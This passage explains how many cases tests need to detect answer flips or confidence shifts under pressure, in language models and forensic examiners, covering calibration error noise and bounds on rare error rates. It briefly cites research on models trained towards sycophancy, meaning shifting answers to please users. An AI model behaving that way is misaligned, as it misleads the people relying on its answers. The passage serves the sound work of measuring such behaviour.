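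Some measures also barely respond to the answer. Xia and colleagues compared ten ways of estimating confidence in 11 language models. Most gave steady results when the wording changed, but were poor at distinguishing answers with different meanings. In a simulation, a measure that reflected only the difficulty of the question, not the answer, had a calibration error of just 0.01.

This creates a problem for the swap test. If confidence stays the same under pressure, the pressure may have had no effect, or the measure may be too insensitive to detect one. The version with new evidence helps separate these explanations, because a measure that doesn't respond to a much sharper photograph probably wouldn't detect the effect of a hint either. Testers should choose their measures before seeing the results, use the same wording throughout and include the form of confidence that real users will see.

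### How many cases a test needs

The number of cases needed depends on the size of the effect. The table shows roughly how many independent cases each condition needs for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, if 10% of answers change without pressure.

| Flip rate under pressure | Cases needed in each condition |
|---|---|
| 30% | 60 |
| 20% | 200 |
| 15% | 690 |

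By the same calculation, the fingerprint experiment with confessions and alibis would have needed about 250 decisions in each condition, rather than the 24 it had, to detect a difference as large as the one it reported. Showing people the same items in both conditions can reduce the number needed, but only if the tester can prevent them from remembering the items.

Detecting a change in confidence may require fewer items than detecting a change in answers, because every item can contribute a measurement. If the change varies between items with a standard deviation of 15 points, about 70 items tested in both versions should be enough to detect an average rise of 5 points.

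Expected calibration error needs larger samples. Even a perfectly calibrated system would score about 0.1 by chance on 100 questions sorted into ten equal bands, because each band has only ten answers. Small differences are therefore hard to interpret. *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that training a model towards sycophancy raised its calibration error by 0.006, but chance would produce a difference at least that large about 38% of the time.

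The rarer an error is, the larger the sample needed to measure its rate. If a test finds no errors in *n* independent cases, the true error rate could be as high as about 3/n, at the usual 95% confidence level. Showing that false matches occur less than 1% of the time therefore takes about 300 different-source comparisons without a false match. Houston's firearms examiners made no false matches in 143 such comparisons, so their true rate could be as high as about 2%. Counting only the 37 definite answers raises that limit to about 8%. Even these limits are optimistic, because many of the comparisons came from the same few cases and so were not independent.

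Running one item 100 times shows how consistently a model judges that item, but not how it will judge others, so it can't replace testing 100 different items. A small police unit that handles 200 comparisons a year and adds 5% as blind tests would have only ten results a year. Even if all ten were correct, the true error rate could still be about 26%, so small units would need to pool their results over several years or with other units that use the same procedure.
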